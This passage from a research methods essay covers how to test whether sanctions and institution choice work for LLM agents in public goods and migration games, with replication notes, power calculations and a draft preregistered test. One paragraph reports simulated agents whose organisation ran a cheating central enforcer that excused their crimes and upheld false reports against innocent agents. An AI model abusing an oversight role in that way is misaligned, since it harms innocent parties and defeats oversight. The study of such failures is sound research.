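If every agent contributes from the start, the experiment never tests whether the institution can deal with an agent that doesn't. High contributions with almost no sanctions are a sign of this problem, because that result fits equally well whether the threat of sanctions prevented all free-riding or made no difference.

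Adding a less cooperative model may not be enough to test enforcement. In one conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons of fish agreed to take 10 after a neighbour proposed a limit, so that group tested persuasion more than enforcement. A simple program that contributes nothing, no matter what happens, is a harder test, and it should play in the control population too.

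A second program can free ride until its fines exceed its gains, then contribute everything. It shows whether agents punish enough to change a member's behavior, while the program that never changes shows whether they keep wasting tokens on punishment that has no effect. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* uses groups of ten with zero, one or two "anchor" agents, which is a useful pattern for choosing how many programs to plant.

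The experimenter should leave planted members out of average contributions and adjust the efficiency target to account for them. If one of seven members is a planted free rider that never contributes, normalized efficiency cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.86, unless rewards create extra tokens.

### Record the exact model

Developers update and retire models, so an experimenter may not be able to repeat a run a year later. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not use the Grok model from the original simulated town because its developer had retired it, so they used a later one. Any difference from the original results could come from that change alone.

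A model's name may not be specific enough to identify which version was tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list dated identifiers for the OpenAI models but only "deepseek-chat" for DeepSeek-V3, and a provider can move an undated name like that to a newer model. One model also appears as Llama 3.3 70B in their paper's tables and as Llama 3.1 70B in two captions. Marsden and colleagues replaced five runs because they could not be certain which model had produced the answers.

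The log should store the identifier the provider returns with each answer, along with the date, settings and full prompt. Repeating a few control runs at the end can reveal whether the model changed during the experiment. At least one model should have downloadable weights, and the experimenter should keep a copy so that others can rerun that part later.

### Which agent results other researchers have repeated

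GovSim has the best replication record of the agent studies discussed here. *Cooperate or Collapse* reported that only the largest models could sustain the shared resource. Curvo and colleagues reran the original code after repairing its setup files. They tested eight of the original models, only in the fishing environment, with three runs per setup. Each model passed or failed as it had in the original study.

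*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) also reproduced most of the original results, including the advantage of larger models. Silverio et al. used newer models and found that some small ones now succeed, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The findings are compatible because the original claim was about the models of 2024.

These studies also show the limits of an exact rerun. Curvo and colleagues confirmed that the prompt about everyone acting alike helped several models, but they used the original wording, so their rerun could not show that most of the benefit came from the number in the prompt. GovSim's standard version gives agents no way to fine or expel anyone, so repeating it successfully provides no evidence about sanctions.

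A re-implementation is weaker evidence than a rerun because its builders have to fill gaps in the original description. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated town from published prompts and logs because the original program was not public. They also adjusted its rules until the Grok agents turned violent, as the agents had in the original. The violence in their baseline therefore does not independently confirm the earlier finding, but comparisons between conditions within the new town are still informative.

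Several agent studies, including those by Teo and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, adapt human experiments to test whether a human finding transfers to agents. Madmoun and Lahlou built new games with punishment, as did Seyedin and colleagues. None of these studies repeats an earlier agent experiment, so agreement between them would be encouraging but would not count as replication.

Researchers often check their own results under altered conditions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried six changes to the payoffs and one new wording on two models, with a single run each. Llama agents almost always joined the sanctioning institution, but the share of o1-mini agents that joined ranged from 12% to 51%. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that range is due to chance. Such checks also reuse the original program, so they would repeat any mistake in it.

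A search in late 2026 found no independent rerun of any agent experiment on punishment or institution choice, though it may have missed a recent one. By contrast, seven laboratories have repeated the human migration experiment. Cost is not the main reason for the gap. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have published their code, and at their prices, ten runs with Llama would cost less than $3. Since anyone can download that model, another team could repeat those runs and add the no-sanctions control that the original experiment lacked.

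## Which results would count against each claim of transfer

No single experiment could refute the statement that human findings about sanctions transfer to agents, because it contains at least six separate claims, and agents could satisfy some but not others. For example, agents might contribute more once punishment is possible and still end up poorer, as people often do.

### Six claims and what would refute them

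| Claim about agents | Human benchmark | Would count against transfer | Would not count | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option to punish raises contributions | Up 7% of the endowment online, and over 5 tokens of 20 in nine of 16 cities | Agents who know about the option, and have room to give more, do not | Contributions already at the maximum | Mostly against, from small models |
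| It raises earnings after costs | Lower on average, higher in some settings | No gain in long games with chat and plenty of free riding | A loss in short games without chat | No suitable test |
| Punishment falls mainly on low contributors | True in most of the 16 cities | High contributors receive as much or more, in several model families | One weak model, or unreadable answers counted as zero | Mixed, from one family |
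| Punished agents then contribute more | 0.3 to 0.6 tokens more per punishment token received | Fined agents respond no more than similar agents who escaped a fine | A fine too small to deter, or missing from the agent's record | Weak support |
| Agents free to choose move to the sanctioning group and earn more there | 64% to 97% join by the last round, with higher earnings in five of seven laboratories | Agents stay out, or join and gain nothing | A preference that depends on which group the prompt lists first | Mixed, with no control |
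| Certain central enforcement does better than peer punishment | More popular if it also fines those who don't fund it, but earnings about equal | Earnings no higher than under peer punishment, after paying the enforcer | A dishonest or unreliable enforcer | One direct comparison, in favour |

The evidence on contributions mostly counts against transfer. Teo found slightly lower final contributions at all six model sizes, though those agents may not have known about the fines. Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine small models, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

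Without punishment, four of the eleven models with complete data in Bin Tareaf's study gave at least 19.4 of their 20 tokens in the last round, so they had almost no room to give more. That can explain why punishment didn't raise a model's contributions, but it can't explain a decrease. Every model in the study was small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results limit the claim but don't refute it for larger models.

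Punishment did not raise people's earnings on average in the online games run by Alsobay and colleagues, so the claim that it raises agents' earnings should be limited to the conditions where human groups are most likely to gain, namely long games with chat and a lot of free riding to prevent. No agent experiment has yet compared earnings with and without punishment under those conditions.

Teo's results on whom agents punish are inconclusive because they changed direction from one model size to the next. If several larger models understood the payoffs and still mainly punished high contributors, that would be strong evidence against transfer.

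The seven-laboratory replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues provides a benchmark for the effect of being punished. Each punishment token a person received was associated with an increase of between 0.31 tokens (Oxford) and 0.64 tokens (Valencia) in that person's next contribution. Baltaji and Varshney (2026) found in *When Transparency Backfires* that agents fined by a leader often gave more in the next round, but that the leaders set fines badly and group earnings suffered.

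An increase in an agent's contribution after a fine is weak evidence by itself that the fine worked, because an agent that gave unusually little in one round will often give more in the next, fined or not. To remove this problem, the program could cancel half of all fines at random before they take effect. If agents whose fines went through don't then contribute more than agents whose fines were cancelled, the fines are not working.

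The evidence that agents choose sanctions is mixed. In the migration game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which had no control without sanctions, the share of agents who chose sanctions ranged from 28% to 100% depending on the model. In the 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026) where agents wrote their own rules, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another. The penalties they did propose were always to be administered by the simulation or an overseer. Agents may therefore accept enforcement but avoid an institution that requires them to do the enforcing themselves.

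The claim that central enforcement works better than peer punishment has been tested directly only in the market run by Ng and Shen. Honest agents there earned almost twice as much with a regulator as with costly peer sanctions, but each condition ran only once. The claim also has to specify that the enforcer is honest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents in a simulated town among three organisations, one of which ran the central program that checked every action. When that organisation was honest, agents committed no crimes. When it cheated, the program let through 71 crimes by the organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false reports against innocent agents. This is a reason for designers to worry, but it does not show that peer punishment beats central enforcement that works.

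### Why a null result needs a smallest effect and enough runs

Several of these claims fail if sanctions make no difference. But an experiment can find no significant difference because the sanctions do nothing or because it had too few groups to detect their effect. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter (the smallest effect of interest) and then run enough groups to detect it.

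For contributions, a margin of 2 tokens out of 20 is reasonable. In a group of twelve with a multiplier of 1.6, an extra 2 tokens from each member makes the group 14.4 tokens richer. That covers three punishment tokens per round, each of which destroys four tokens, so a smaller gain would leave little to spend on enforcement. Bin Tareaf used the same margin, 10% of the endowment, to decide whether agents' contributions matched people's, and fixed it before the first run.

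The number of groups needed under each condition, n, depends on the difference to be detected, δ, and on the standard deviation between groups, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times \sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Suppose the standard deviation among groups playing under the same rules is 5 tokens. With 24 groups per condition, as in Teo's experiment, the smallest difference between conditions that an experimenter can reliably detect is about 4 tokens. Detecting a difference of 2 tokens requires 98 groups per condition, because halving the difference quadruples the number of groups needed.

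Even a threshold of 2 tokens would miss the average effect in online human groups, where punishment raised contributions by 1.4 tokens out of 20. Detecting an effect that small would take 200 groups per condition. The online groups had little room to improve, though, and punishment closed about a quarter of their gap to full contribution. Agents who start by contributing half of their endowment would have to give 2.6 more tokens to close the same share of their gap.

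The assumed standard deviation of 5 tokens may be too high when every agent runs on the same model. Bin Tareaf ran the game without punishment 30 times for most models, and the standard deviation of last-round contributions never exceeded 2 tokens. With a standard deviation of 2, about 17 groups per condition are enough to detect a 2-token difference. Groups that mix models, and models that swing between giving everything and giving nothing, will vary more. A short pilot can measure the variation before the experimenter sets the number of groups.

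Once the smallest effect is set at 2 tokens, a result counts against transfer only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gain lies below that value. With 24 groups per condition and a standard deviation of 5, the interval extends about 2.4 tokens either side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a 2-token gain. If sanctions had no effect, an experiment with 24 groups per condition would rule out such a gain only about 40% of the time, while one with 98 would do so 88% of the time.

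Teo's results show that this rule can give a clear answer even in a small experiment. If the standard deviation was 5 tokens, the falls at five of the six model sizes were large enough to rule out a gain of 2 tokens. The weakness of that evidence is that the experiment lacked a warning about fines, and adding more groups would not fix that problem.

More runs with a single prompt do not help much either. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence at a time to agents' profiles in a public goods game and compared results with and without it across 268 combinations of model and prompt wording. Eight combinations were enough to identify the leading sentence. But samples of 40 combinations reproduced the full study's conclusions about which sentences had an effect only 80% of the time, because effects near zero stayed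 uncertain. Different wordings of a sentence about disliking inequality moved contributions in opposite directions.

### A draft test of the claim about choice

The claim that agents move to the sanctioning group and earn more there is the easiest to test formally, because Lo Iacono and colleagues preregistered criteria for it. The draft criteria below adapt theirs, replacing each laboratory with a language model.

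- *Models*: eight models, two from each of four developers. Each model plays in 12 populations with real sanctions and 12 control populations.
- *Game*: the human migration game, with 12 agents, 30 rounds and the original payoffs. The prompt tells every agent to maximize its own earnings. In the public goods game run by Liu, Shang and colleagues, this instruction left contributions near zero, which gives sanctions plenty of room to raise them.
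- *Control*: agents choose between the same two groups, but the points that members of the second group can assign change nobody's earnings, and the prompt tells them so.
- *Order*: half of the populations see the sanctioning group listed first. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, so an apparent preference for sanctions could be a preference for whatever comes first.
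- *Exclusions*: a model gets no verdict if it fails a quiz on the payoffs, if more than 5% of its answers are unreadable, or if its control populations already contribute 18 tokens or more.

A model passes if it meets all three criteria, using averages over the last five rounds:

- *Choice*: most agents choose the sanctioning group in at least 10 of the 12 populations, and at least 75% of all agents choose it. If either majority were equally likely, 10 or more populations would lean the same way only 3.9% of the time.
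- *Contributions*: populations with real sanctions contribute significantly more than the controls.
- *Earnings*: they also earn significantly more, after the costs of sanctions.

The human criteria compare the two institutions within each population, which does not work when one is empty. Comparing whole populations with controls avoids this problem and prevents cooperative agents from creating a difference just by gathering in one place. If agents in the control populations join the group with worthless points just as often, the model can still pass, but its agents were evidently not choosing enforcement.

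A model fails if fewer than half of its agents choose sanctions, or if the 90% interval for the gain in contributions or earnings lies entirely below 2 tokens. A result that meets neither the passing nor the failing criteria is undecided.

Twelve populations per condition are enough to detect a difference of nearly 6 tokens if the standard deviation is 5, or about 2.4 tokens if it is 2. In the seven human laboratories, final-round contributions were 9 to 18 tokens higher in the sanctioning institution, so an effect of that size would be easy to detect. A difference in earnings would be harder to detect, because earnings were only 4.5 to 8.9 tokens higher in the five laboratories that met every criterion. If a model's populations vary a lot, the result could be inconclusive even if its agents benefited as much as people did. The plan should therefore specify how many populations the experimenter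 will add in that case, and adjust the significance level to account for analyzing the data twice.

The experimenter should deposit the plan, prompts and analysis code in a registry that freezes them before the first run. Bin Tareaf deposited a plan about three hours before the first recorded run, which shows that preregistration need not delay this kind of work. However, Bin Tareaf never converted the deposit into a frozen registration.

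### What the pattern across models would mean

No sensible version of the claim covers every model, since two of the seven human laboratories also fell short. The general claim is that most current models behave this way, and the plan should state which results would defeat it:

| Result among the eight models | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Six or more pass | The general claim stands, with any failures as named exceptions |
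| Five or more fail | The general claim is defeated |
| Any other mixture of passes and failures | The claim holds only for the models that passed |
| No mixture, and fewer than six passes or five failures | No verdict until more populations have played |

Because there are two models per developer, five failures or six passes must involve at least three developers. Failures caused by one company's training methods therefore cannot refute the general claim on their own.

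Mixed results would be most useful if the failures had something in common. If both models from one developer failed and most others passed, a designer could avoid that developer's models or use a different institution for them. If the failures followed no pattern, the designer would have to test each model separately. Failure by a single model, even in many populations, would narrow the claim without refuting it.

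Passing the six tests would show that agents reach the same outcome as people, but not that they reach it in the same way. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found that agents in a different game matched people's outcome but reached it differently. This matters if a designer later changes the institution, because agents that joined for different reasons than people did may also react differently to a higher fine or a new rule.

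### Whether a verdict can outlast the models

Bin Tareaf's results give some support to the objection that models change too quickly for any verdict to be useful. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, cooperated in all of them.

An experimenter can rerun the same test whenever a developer releases a model. The draft test needs at most 25,920 decisions per model (24 populations, 12 agents, 30 rounds and three decisions per round). At the prices Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid in early 2025, the test would have cost roughly $23 with Llama-3.3-70B and $4,500 with o1-preview. The cost could be somewhat higher because prompts for 12 agents are longer than their prompts for seven. For most models, this is a small expense for a company about to hand its purchasing to a population of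 agents.

Rerunning the test also shows whether a finding is stable enough to rely on. Lo Iacono and colleagues began collecting data 13 years after the original experiment was published and still confirmed its main results in most laboratories. If the result for agents reversed with every other model release, that would count against the general claim even if the newest models passed the test, because a designer could not expect the next ones to pass.

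Repeated testing has two weaknesses. Once the prompts and results are public, they can enter the training text of later models, which may then reproduce the published result. The experimenter should therefore keep at least one version of the game unpublished and compare its results with those of the published version. Repeated tests also produce more reversals by chance. If sanctions have no effect and an experimenter tests eight successive releases at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is about 34%. A designer who sees the result change should test new populations before changing the institution.
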